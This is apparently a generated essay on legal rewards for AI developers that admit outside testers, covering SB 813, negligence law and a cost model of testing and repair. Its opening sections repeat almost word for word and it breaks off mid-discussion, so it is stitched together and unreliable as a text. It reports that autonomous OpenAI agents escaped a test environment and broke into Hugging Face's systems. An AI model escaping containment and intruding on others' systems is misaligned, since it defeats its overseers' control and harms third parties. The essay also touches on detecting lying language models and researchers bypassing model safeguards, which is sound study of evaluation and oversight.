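# Legal rewards for AI developers that open their models to outside testing and research

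## What developers are offered, and what they give in return

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models still mostly decide which outsiders may examine those models and how closely. Several laws and bills try to influence that decision by rewarding developers that grant outside access, which means letting people they do not control examine their models, records or staff. The reward is either some protection when an injured person sues or an easier way to show a regulator that the developer follows the rules. California's SB 813 began in 2025 as an offer of protection in lawsuits. In September 2026, the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney announced the signing of a much weaker version in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers developers that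 sign it an easier way to prove compliance.

Developers may give outsiders access to anything from a chat window to the minutes of board meetings. The legal protection they get in return ranges from early dismissal of a lawsuit to a slightly better argument in front of a jury. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) single out broad protection from liability in exchange for a shallow audit by unqualified auditors as worse than no deal at all.

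### Who wants access, and to what

Auditors check a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard, such as a law or the company's own published policies. Evaluators test models, often before release, for dangerous abilities such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack. Academic researchers pick their own questions and mostly study products already on sale. The groups overlap; for example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, has also reviewed a developer's written risk assessment, which is closer to an audit.

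The shallowest access is the public interface, where a tester sends prompts and reads replies like any customer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safeguards on the public product hide what the model can do, and that query limits may leave a tester with too few results for sound statistics. A model that declines to explain how to grow a pathogen may lack the knowledge, or it may have been trained to refuse. To tell these apart, evaluators ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and for permission to switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers. They also ask for the internal reasoning text that many models write before a final answer, because it can show whether a poor result was a refusal or a real limit. All of this is still black-box access,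 since the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

Grey-box access gives testers partial access to the model's internals. They might see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, or some of the internal signals (activations) that pass through its layers, or they might retrain the model on chosen examples to see what harmful behavior emerges. White-box access covers all the internal signals and allows much freer retraining. The most extensive access is to the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer, so Brundage and colleagues list access to them only in forms that protect privacy.

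Access to documents and staff lets auditors answer different questions. They can read incident reports, release approvals and records of computing use, and interview the people responsible, to learn whether a company follows its own safety rules and whether it runs risky models internally that no customer ever sees. The length of access also limits what evaluators can do. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. In a week, testers can run their existing tests but can seldom design new ones.

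*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated audits with small neural networks as the auditors, varying how much of the audited model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditing network was. More queries and a larger network helped more than seeing more of the model when the task was to measure whether a simple classifier treated two groups differently. Seeing more of the model was decisive for catching a developer that passed off the model's response to a different input as the real one, and seeing one hidden layer was crucial for detecting lies by four large language models. The experiments are simplified and the classifiers in them are tiny, so the exact trade-offs will not carry over to a real audit, but the results suggest that a law that rewards "access" without defining it may lead to plenty of testing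 and very little protection against a developer that misleads its tester.

### Why developers hold back

Some of the reluctance is about time and money. Staff have to set up secure systems, supervise visitors and answer questions, and a longer evaluation can delay a release. The computing bill can also be large. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation of the incident used about $400,000 worth of model queries, which OpenAI supplied free, according to the news article *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The investigation was still restricted. Goyal and colleagues write that it was the only outside investigation, and that three researchers carried it out over six days in OpenAI's offices, on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model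 involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

Outside testing can also expose a developer's secrets. Even word probabilities can let a skilled outsider work out a model's size and design, and an evaluator who serves several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Stolen weights would be worse than either. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. One of these people said the measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from serving two developers at once. Another person, who knew of past dealings, said that what a company regards as a trade secret can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge a risk. That problem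 seems harder to me than theft, because no security measure or contract can separate the secret from the information the evaluator needs.

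## What developers are offered, and what they give in return

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models still mostly decide which outsiders may examine them and how closely. Several laws and bills offer developers something in return for outside access, which means letting people the developer does not control examine its models, records or staff. The developer receives either some protection when an injured person sues or an easier way to show a regulator that it follows the rules. California's SB 813 began in 2025 as an offer of protection in lawsuits, but it had become a much weaker measure by the time the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney announced its signing in September 2026, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers developers that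 sign it an easier way to prove compliance.

Developers may give outsiders as little as a chat window or as much as the minutes of board meetings. In return, they may get lawsuits dismissed early, or only a slightly better argument to make to a jury. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn against giving a company broad protection from liability in exchange for a shallow audit by unqualified auditors. They argue that this would leave almost everyone worse off.

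### Who wants access, and to what

Auditors check a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard such as a law or the developer's own published policies. Evaluators test models, often before release, for dangerous abilities such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack. Academic researchers pick their own questions and mostly study products already on sale. These groups overlap, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, has also reviewed a developer's written risk assessment, which is closer to an audit.

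The shallowest access is the public interface, where a tester sends prompts and reads replies like any customer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that safeguards on the public product can hide what the model can do, and that query limits may leave a tester with too few results for sound statistics. If a model declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have been trained to refuse. To tell these apart, evaluators ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and for permission to switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers. They also ask for the reasoning text that many models write before a final answer, because it can show whether a poor result was a refusal or a real limit. This is all still black-box access,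 since the tester cannot inspect the model's internal workings.

Grey-box access exposes part of the model's inner workings. The tester might see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, see some of the internal signals (activations) that pass through its layers, or retrain the model on chosen examples to reveal hidden harmful behavior. White-box access covers all the internal signals and allows much freer retraining. The most extensive access is to the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer, so Brundage and colleagues list access to them only in a privacy-preserving form.

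An auditor who reads incident reports, release approvals and records of computing use, and interviews the people responsible, can also learn whether a company follows its own safety rules and whether it runs risky models internally that customers never see. The length of access matters as well. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A week is long enough to run existing tests but seldom long enough to design new ones.

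How much of a model a tester needs to see depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, using small neural networks as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditing network was. More queries and a larger network helped more than seeing more of the model when the task was to measure whether a simple classifier treated two groups differently. Seeing more of the model was decisive for catching a developer that passed off the model's response to some other input as the real one. In detecting lies by four large language models, seeing one hidden layer made the crucial difference. The experiments are simplified, and the exact trade-offs will probably not carry over to a real audit. Still, they suggest that a law which rewards "access"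 without specifying what testers must be able to see may lead to plenty of testing but little protection against a developer that misleads its tester.

### Why developers hold back

Developers are reluctant partly because outside testing takes time and money. Staff have to set up secure systems, supervise visitors and answer questions, and a longer evaluation can delay a release. The computing can also be expensive. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation of the incident used about $400,000 worth of model queries, which OpenAI supplied free, according to the news article *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The investigation was also restricted. According to Goyal and colleagues, it was the only outside investigation, and three researchers carried it out over six days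 in OpenAI's offices, on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

Outside access also puts a developer's secrets at risk. Even word probabilities can let a skilled outsider work out a model's size and design, and an evaluator who serves several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Theft of the model's weights would be worse than either. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. The measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. Charnock and colleagues think that on-site work, expiring accounts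 and confidentiality agreements can probably contain the risk of leaks, though they rely on practice in other industries to support this. Such precautions help less when the information a company regards as a trade secret is the same information an evaluator needs to judge a risk, a problem that another of Reuters' sources raised.

Developers also worry about bad publicity. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, says that few companies let outside specialists test their systems, for fear of exposing flaws. A written report of a flaw can also be used against the developer later. Suppose an evaluator reports in March that a model gives dangerous medical advice, and in June someone follows that advice and is hurt. The injured person's lawyer and regulators will want the March report because it shows that the developer knew about the problem. A developer that never allowed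 the evaluation would have no such report to hand over.

Legal protection directly addresses this last fear. It does nothing to prevent leaks, and it doesn't cover the expense of staff time, though a company may think the protection is worth that expense.

Developers sometimes give outsiders access without any legal reward. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's because it wants to be accountable but cannot publish information that would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators who work inside a company this way are called "embedded" evaluators, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. OpenAI followed in November with pilots for four organizations,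 and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months under rules that limited their access, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

These arrangements weaken the case that developers will never admit outsiders unless the law rewards them, but they do not settle who sets the terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the same complaint in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he welcomed the program as voluntary. Over a hundred researchers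 and practitioners had already asked for firmer terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including full editorial control for the evaluator and openness about what access it had. If a legal reward adds anything, it will probably be by securing conditions like these, which a company can otherwise grant or withdraw as it likes.

### Negligence and the rewards

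Most of the protections on offer concern negligence, the ordinary legal claim that someone caused harm through carelessness. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries that result from a lack of "ordinary care or skill". The person suing (the plaintiff) has to show that the defendant owed her a duty to be careful, fell short of it, and so caused her injury. The level of care required, called the standard of care, is roughly what a reasonable company would have done in the same position, given what it knew or should have known. A developer that tested sensibly and fixed what it found may win even though its model did harm, because harm alone does not prove negligence.

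An invented case shows what each reward would change. A landlord uses a developer's AI model to answer tenants' questions. A tenant asks why her gas heater keeps going out, the model tells her to tape over a vent, and carbon monoxide puts her in hospital for three weeks. She sues the developer for $2 million. An outside auditor certified the model four months before the accident, and the certificate is still valid. But the developer's files contain an email in which an engineer warned that the model gave unsafe advice about gas appliances, and nobody acted on the warning.

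**Immunity** is the strongest reward. The law bars the claim altogether, and once the developer shows that it qualifies, the judge dismisses the case, perhaps before the tenant's lawyer can demand any documents, so the email may never come out. The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected in its analysis of SB 813, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), that immunity leaves the injured person to bear the loss and takes away a reason to be careful. Brundage and colleagues would keep any shield narrow. They see the best case for one where, unlike in the tenant's case, a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even the best precautions could not plausibly have prevented.

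An **affirmative defense** is a fact that, if the defendant proves it, defeats a claim even when the plaintiff has otherwise proved her case. How much protection it gives depends on which fact the defendant must prove. Under the March 2025 text of SB 813, the developer had only to prove that an approved private body had certified the model at the time of the injury, and the defense failed only against claims of intentional misconduct. The developer could win by producing its certificate, even if an email showed that it knew about the hazard. The California Senate Judiciary Committee therefore called the result "near total immunity". A legislature could instead make the developer prove that it had told the auditor about every known hazard. The email would then defeat the defense, unless the auditor had seen it.

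Under a **rebuttable presumption** of due care, the court must conclude that the developer was careful unless contrary evidence overcomes the presumption. The tenant would lose without such evidence, but she has the email. Under the replacement wording that SB 813's author accepted in April 2025, admissible evidence that the court finds contrary to the presumption overcomes it, and the trial then continues much as it would have without a certificate. A plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness, so a presumption this easy to overcome gives the developer fairly little extra protection. A stricter presumption, such as one that only "clear and convincing" evidence could overcome, would protect the developer much more.

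A law may simply let the court hear the **audit as evidence**. The jury then weighs the certificate against the email and decides. Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group that opposed SB 813, told the committee that courts can already do this, since a company may argue that it met its duty by following sound standards. Such a law mainly removes doubt about whether the jury will see the certificate. The audit can also hurt the developer if the auditor mentioned gas heaters in it.

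**Smaller fines** matter if a regulator opens its own case over the accident, but they would not help the developer against the tenant. Brundage and colleagues describe schemes in which a company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it promptly and corrects it can receive a reduced penalty, or none, with exceptions for serious or bad-faith cases. The developer in the example would struggle to qualify because it left the problem alone.

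**Compliance recognition** means that a regulator accepts a practice, such as following a code, as a way for a company to show that it meets its legal duties. The developer then doesn't have to devise and defend its own method. The tenant can still sue, although the developer's lawyers might cite the regulator's acceptance as further evidence of care. A company that worries more about its regulator than about injured users might well prefer this to a weak presumption in court.

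### Two meanings of "safe harbor"

Lawyers call several of these rewards a "safe harbor", as the law firm Pillsbury did with the defense in the 2025 version of SB 813. A developer safe harbor is a rule that protects a developer from some legal consequence if it meets stated conditions. Security researchers use the same term for a promise made to them. HackerOne, a company through which firms invite outsiders to look for security flaws, defines it as an organization's statement that it authorizes good-faith research and will not take legal action over it. "Non-retaliation promise" is a clearer name for this second meaning. Under such a promise, the developer gives up its own claims against researchers, whereas under a developer safe harbor, injured people or the state give something up.

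*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains why researchers want such a promise. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which a safety researcher may need to try. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. One artist repeatedly lost access to Midjourney, without warning, while showing that its image generator reproduced existing works.

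The promise drafted by Longpre and colleagues has a legal part and a technical part. In the legal part, the developer agrees not to sue researchers under US computer-intrusion or copyright-circumvention law, and waives conflicting terms of service, as long as they follow rules on privacy, avoiding harm and reporting flaws. In the technical part, it agrees to make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, and to offer an appeal when it does. Longpre and colleagues insist that the company should not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were at the time under their own policies. The promise cannot prevent a criminal prosecution, and it does not give researchers access to model weights or internal documents.

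In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbor for AI researchers. Companies that adopt it also commit to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorized work, CyberScoop reported. A legislature could limit developers' own legal protection to those that have promised researchers a safe harbor. Without that condition, a developer could hold a certificate that shields it from the injured tenant's lawsuit and still close the account of a graduate student who reports the faulty heater advice.

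## How legal protection changes a developer's decision to allow testing

A developer that lets outsiders test an AI system pays for the testing now and may pay more in court later, if the test report helps an injured person prove her case. A small economic model sets these costs side by side. Suppose that an AI system has a probability p₀ of causing harm worth H dollars. Testing costs c and turns up a hazard, which the developer can fix at a further cost f, lowering the probability of harm to p₁. If the harm happens, the developer has to pay for all of it with probability q₀ if it never allowed testing, and with probability q₁ if it did. A developer that cares only about money compares three expected costs:

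- Staying untested costs p₀ · q₀ · H.
- Testing without fixing the hazard costs c + p₀ · q₁ · H.
- Testing and fixing costs c + f + p₁ · q₁ · H.

It will test and fix rather than stay untested if

c + f + p₁ · q₁ · H < p₀ · q₀ · H

Once it has tested, the money for the test is gone either way, and it will fix the hazard only if

f < (p₀ − p₁) · q₁ · H

Legal protection lowers q₁. This makes testing more attractive under the first condition but makes the fix less attractive under the second, because the fix benefits the developer only by reducing its chance of having to pay.

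In a hypothetical case, an AI system has a 10% chance of causing $100 million in harm. A $1 million test and a $1 million fix would lower that chance to 6%. The test is worth having, since $2 million of spending prevents $4 million of expected harm. If the system is not tested and causes the harm, the developer has a 50% chance of having to pay for it.

| Chance of liability after testing (q₁) | Stay untested | Test only | Test and fix | Cheapest for the developer |
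|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $5.0m | $9.0m | $6.8m | Stay untested |
| 40% | $5.0m | $5.0m | $4.4m | Test and fix |
| 20% | $5.0m | $3.0m | $3.2m | Test only |
| 20% if fixed, 80% if not | $5.0m | $9.0m | $3.2m | Test and fix |

When q₁ is 80%, the test records are strong evidence against the developer, and it refuses testing because testing and repairing would cost it $1.8 million more than staying ignorant. When q₁ is 20%, the protection is so generous that the developer allows testing but leaves the hazard in place, because a $1 million repair would save it only $800,000 in expected liability. Unconditional protection leads to both the test and the repair only if it brings q₁ between 25% and 50%. No legislature can measure these probabilities, and they vary by developer and hazard, so landing in that range would be mostly luck.

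In the last row, only a developer that fixes what the testers find gets the protection. Leaving the hazard alone costs the developer $9.0 million, while repairing it costs $3.2 million. The lower limit of 25% disappears, and even complete immunity after a fix would work, leaving the developer with a cost of $2.0 million. The reduced-penalty schemes that Brundage and colleagues describe have this form, since they require correction as well as auditing and disclosure.

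However, the condition is only as effective as the check on the repair. Suppose the developer can spend $100,000 on a patch that satisfies the certifier but leaves the probability of harm at 10%. The developer's total cost is then $3.1 million, slightly less than the $3.2 million for a real repair. The developer has a reason to prefer the real repair only if some liability remains afterwards. In this example, it must face at least a 22.5% chance of paying.

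Injured people also do better when the protection is small. Without testing, they suffer $10 million of expected harm and recover $5 million, so they bear $5 million. If the developer fixes the hazard and still faces a 45% chance of liability, they bear $3.3 million. At 20% they bear $4.8 million, and under complete immunity $6 million, which is more than they bear without testing. A legislature that grants immunity when a modest reduction would have been enough therefore gives the developer an extra benefit at the victims' expense.

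### Why liability can discourage a company from looking

Lawsuits are an attractive way to control risk when a company understands its risks better than a regulator could. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists this difference in knowledge as one of four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation. The other three are whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that regulation by itself does not reduce risk by the right amount because the regulator knows too little. The argument for liability is weaker if the company doesn't know its risks either and has to look for them, as an AI developer does.

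Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, explain why a company might choose not to look for wrongdoing by its employees. They study a firm that is strictly liable for that wrongdoing, meaning that it pays however careful it was. Monitoring deters some employees but makes the remaining offenses easier for the authorities to detect. In their example, five employees break the law if the firm doesn't monitor, and the authorities catch one in five, so the firm expects to pay one fine. If it monitors, only three break the law, but the authorities catch half of them, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. A bigger fine makes monitoring even less attractive.

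Arlen and Kraakman would make the penalty depend on whether the firm monitored, investigated and reported. A firm would face a large penalty by default and a smaller one if it did all three. The smaller penalty should still equal the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that on average the firm pays for the damage it does. They would not exempt a diligent firm entirely, because a firm that escapes liability just by being careful can ignore the harm it still causes, and so does too much of the activity that causes it. A ProMarket article also opposes exempting companies from liability when they adopt a compliance program that looks effective.

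The same thing can happen in the AI example. Suppose that releasing the system would earn the developer $4 million, and that the system's total value to society is also $4 million. Without protection, the developer faces at least $5.0 million in expected costs from release, so it keeps the system off the market. The conditional reward in the table's last row cuts those costs to $3.2 million, so the developer releases the system, even though $6 million of expected harm remains after the fix.

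Arlen and Kraakman assume that firms maximize profit and that courts can tell good monitoring from bad. The second assumption is strong for AI, where testing methods are new and change quickly. They write mainly about employees who break the law on purpose, but they argue that the basic structure also applies to accidents for which a firm is strictly liable.

The model in *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) is closer to the AI case because the firm cannot repair a harm until it has paid to find out what the harm is. The paper opens with the Coors brewery in Golden, Colorado, where a costly internal review found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations its own agency would otherwise never have known about.

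They prove that under strict liability such a firm investigates too little, for two reasons. First, an investigation may find harms that cost more to repair than the repair is worth, and the firm's own records then make it more likely to pay for them. Second, the firm undervalues the harms it would repair. A fine just large enough to make an informed firm carry out repairs is too small to make an ignorant firm investigate, since the ignorant firm is less likely to get caught. A negligence rule removes only the first problem, because a firm doesn't have to pay for harms that a reasonable firm would leave unrepaired.

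The 80% in the worked example may be too pessimistic, because a court applying negligence law should treat a developer that tested and made a sensible repair better than one that tested and did nothing. If the chance of liability were 40% after a repair and 90% without one, the developer would test and fix at a cost of $4.4 million, even without special protection. The case for a reward therefore depends partly on courts or juries giving developers too little credit for repairs, or on developers expecting them to.

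### Penalizing ignorance instead of rewarding tests

In principle, Pfaff and Sanchirico prefer a heavier penalty for firms that have not investigated. In the AI example, a rule that raised the untested developer's chance of liability from 50% to 80% would bring the cost of staying untested to $8.0 million. That is more than the $6.8 million cost of testing and fixing, even if the test records were as damaging as before. Injured people would bear only $1.2 million of the expected harm, much less than under any of the rewards.

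Courts might be able to encourage testing without a new statute. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that when an industry regards adversarial testing before release as good practice, a developer's failure to do it can be evidence of carelessness. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues similarly that if a developer controlled the logs and kept them badly or selectively, the gaps should count as evidence of a defective design, and the developer may have to prove what happened. Both are proposals about how judges should reason, although *Operational Agency* maintains that courts have started to reason this way. It also points out that risk logs and safety filters are open to discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can demand the other's documents. The same body of law can therefore create risk whether or not a developer tests, and the developer's decision depends on which risk its lawyers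 think is greater.

A court usually cannot observe how hard a company looked for problems, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest basing penalties on things the court can observe. One option is to add a penalty for any harm the firm would have repaired if it had known. Another is to reduce the penalty when a revealing internal document led the regulator to the violation, since firms that investigate are the ones likely to have such documents. In their numerical example, the fine is eight times the harm when no such document turned up. A multiple that large would be hard to obtain in an ordinary negligence suit, where damages are mostly meant to match the loss. Their proof also assumes that an investigation finds everything and a repair removes all the harm, and neither is true of AI testing.

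### Discounts for owning up

A developer that has found a hazard must also decide whether to tell anyone. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that the state can save money by giving offenders who report themselves a lower but certain penalty. Suppose a company faces a $10 million fine and a 20% chance of getting caught. If the state offers to settle for just under $2 million, the company will accept, because its expected fine for keeping quiet is $2 million. Deterrence hardly changes, and the state no longer has to investigate companies that come forward. However, Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that the offenders in this theory already know what they have done. The discount does much less to encourage companies to look for violations they don't know about.

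Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, adds a benefit that matters more for AI: companies that report always clean up when it is worth doing, whereas companies that stay silent clean up only when the authorities catch them. The state can also spend less on enforcement by threatening silent companies with stiffer penalties. A chatbot with a dangerous flaw may keep giving millions of users the same bad advice until somebody acts, so an early report could prevent a lot of harm.

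The US Environmental Protection Agency used this logic in its 1995 audit policy. As Pfaff and Sanchirico describe it, a firm could avoid the entire part of a fine based on the violation's seriousness if it found the problem through systematic auditing, disclosed it within 10 days and corrected it within 60. The policy excluded violations that had caused, or might cause, serious harm. A similar exclusion in an AI law would leave out many of the hazards pre-release evaluators look for.

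These results are also harder to apply to lawsuits. A regulator that reduces a fine gives up the state's own money, but a statute that reduces the damages a developer owes takes money from the injured person, who had no part in the bargain and gains nothing from the enforcement costs it saves. The theory of self-reporting therefore supports smaller regulatory fines much better than it supports immunity from private claims.

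Discounts on fines can increase misconduct. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, model a company that designs its manager's pay to maximize profit after fines. If misconduct is profitable despite the fines, a discount for self-reporting or for a compliance program makes it more profitable. The company may then do more of it before coming forward, and total harm can rise even though each episode is shorter. This result depends on enforcement being too weak to deter the company, which they argue is common for large corporations. Stafford (2008) finds a milder problem in environmental enforcement. More lenient future treatment for firms that police themselves increases auditing, repair and disclosure of accidental violations, but under reasonable conditions self-policing can replace deliberate compliance. An AI developer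 might similarly spend less on safety during training because it expects to find and report problems later. The calculation at the start of this section omits this effect because it treats the initial 10% risk as fixed.

### How much liability developers face

Protection from lawsuits is worth only as much as the liability it removes. In the example, that is at most $5 million, the expected cost of staying untested. If developers of untested systems had to pay in only 20% of cases, that expected cost would be $2 million. The test and the fix together also cost $2 million, so even complete immunity would give the developer no financial reason to test.

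California law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316* (2025), bars a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute that its system caused the injury, blame somebody else or argue that the harm was unforeseeable. A test report can weaken that last defense, because a developer can hardly call a hazard unforeseeable if an evaluator had already described it.

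People have also started to sue AI developers over serious injuries. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to go ahead. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California court in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who also died by suicide sued OpenAI. These suits show that developers cannot count on early dismissal. They are weak evidence of how often plaintiffs will win, because a judge who lets a claim proceed has not decided that it is true.

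Both families brought claims of strict product liability as well as negligence. In a product liability claim, the plaintiff has to prove that the product was defective, but generally not that the company was careless. A presumption that the developer took due care would therefore not affect a large part of such a case. The certificate in the March 2025 text of California's SB 813 would have protected the developer far more, because it was a defense to any claim for personal injury or property damage except one of intentional misconduct.

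A large developer can easily afford to pay damages for one death. It faces serious liability when the same flaw injures many users, and a single test report could then support all their claims. A developer's lawyers would probably value protection most in those cases.

The threat of a lawsuit weakens again for the very largest harms. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes accidents in which the person or firm responsible can't afford to pay for all the harm. Suppose the developer in the example could pay only $50 million of the $100 million. Staying untested would now cost it $2.5 million. Testing and fixing would be cheaper only if q₁ were below about 17%, but after testing, the developer would make the fix only if q₁ were above 50%. No unconditional protection can satisfy both requirements. A reward tied to the fix could still work, but it would have to come close to complete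 immunity.

A start-up could reach this point after one bad accident. The richest developers would reach it only after a catastrophe, such as an engineered epidemic, and victims might also struggle to prove whose AI system had contributed. Such catastrophes are among the harms that outside evaluators most want to test for, but the possibility of being sued over them gives a developer little reason to seek protection. Two of Shavell's four considerations, inability to pay and the chance of escaping suit, favor regulation here.

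Companies may still act on an exaggerated fear of liability. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), insurers and policyholders sometimes find lawyers more useful than safety engineers for limiting liability, and companies suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The paper cites evidence of this from cyber insurance and says there is no reason to think AI will be different. This supports the idea that fear of creating records deters testing, but it doesn't show how much legal protection developers would need. Some may need none, since Anthropic and OpenAI both let in embedded evaluators in 2026 without any legal reward. Protecting such developers would reward testing that was going to happen anyway.

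### Keeping test results out of court

If developers mainly fear that a testing report will be used against them, a legislature could keep it out of court with an evidentiary privilege and leave the rest of liability law unchanged. Arlen and Kraakman write that at least 18 American states had granted such a privilege for companies' environmental audits by the end of 1996. It often covered notes, photographs and surveys as well as the audit report. It was generally available only to firms that promptly reported what they found and moved to remedy it.

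In the AI example, a perfect privilege would lower the tested developer's chance of liability from 80% to 50%, the same as if it had never tested. Testing and fixing would then cost $5.0 million, the same as not testing. The privilege removes the penalty for testing but adds no reason to test, which is also Arlen and Kraakman's criticism of the environmental version. If the test were slightly cheaper, testing would cost less than not testing, so a privilege could persuade developers that were already close to agreeing.

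The privilege would leave people injured by the products of developers that test anyway worse off. Such a developer would fix the hazard with or without the privilege, so the privilege would not make anyone safer. It would reduce the amount victims recover from $4.8 million to $3.0 million of the $6 million in expected harm that remains.

Individual plaintiffs lose more if the legislature draws the privilege broadly. In the earlier example, the tenant poisoned by carbon monoxide relied on an engineer's email warning about gas appliances. She could still use the email if the privilege covered only the audit report. But if it covered everything written for the audit, and the engineer had sent the warning in answer to an auditor's question, she would lose her best evidence. Companies would soon learn to route awkward correspondence through the audit so that the privilege covered it.

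Arlen and Kraakman also object that a privilege hides evidence against the individuals responsible as well as against the firm, and that the government has to spend money rediscovering what the company already knows. Because fewer cases succeed, penalties in the rest must be higher to deter as well as before, which makes it more likely that a firm cannot pay. They consider letting the authorities use a firm's findings against its employees but not against the firm, though they doubt that any company would trust prosecutors to ignore what they had read.

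California already has a narrower rule for repairs. Under section 1151 of its Evidence Code, a plaintiff cannot use precautions that a defendant took after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent beforehand. A developer can therefore patch its system after the tenant's injury without the patch counting as an admission. The rule does not cover tests done before the injury. A legislature could extend it by barring plaintiffs from using a pre-accident repair as proof of carelessness, while still letting them use the test report to show what the developer knew and when. This would protect developers that act on their test results, and plaintiffs could still use the evidence against developers that ignore them.

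A broader privilege would also make it harder for evaluators to publish. If the protection lasts only while the report stays confidential, as legal privileges often do, a developer has one more reason to demand secrecy, and other developers whose systems have the same flaw will not learn about it.

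## California's SB 813: from immunity to a piece of evidence

When Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025, it would have made occupational therapists keep patient records for ten years instead of seven. A month later he replaced the whole text, as California's legislature allows, with a plan for private bodies to certify AI models. He amended the bill seven more times before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects every version, and across them the protection for developers shrinks from nearly complete to almost none.

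| Version | Who would oversee the certifiers | Effect of a certificate or audit in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 26, 2025 | Attorney General | Defeats any injury or property claim except one of intentional misconduct |
| May 1, 2025 | Attorney General | Creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 5, 2026 | A new state commission | None stated |
| June 16, 2026 | A differently designed commission | None stated |
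| July 2, 2026 | The same commission | Relevant but not conclusive, if the audit followed a published standard |
| August 26, 2026 (signed September 9) | Government Operations Agency | Relevant but not conclusive, if the audit followed an "identified" standard |

### How certification would have worked

Under the March 2025 text, a private body that wanted to certify AI would apply to California's Attorney General to become a multistakeholder regulatory organization (MRO). The main part of the application was a plan, which had to explain how the body would audit models and deal with cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear threats; malign persuasion; and models that act autonomously or leave their developer's control. The plan also had to set out how developers would disclose risks, incidents and repairs to the MRO, how long a certificate would last, and how big a model update would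 require a new certificate.

The Attorney General would then decide whether the plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", looking at the applicant's staff, methods and independence from the AI industry. The Attorney General could reject a plan but not change it, and had to approve at least one MRO. Approval lasted three years.

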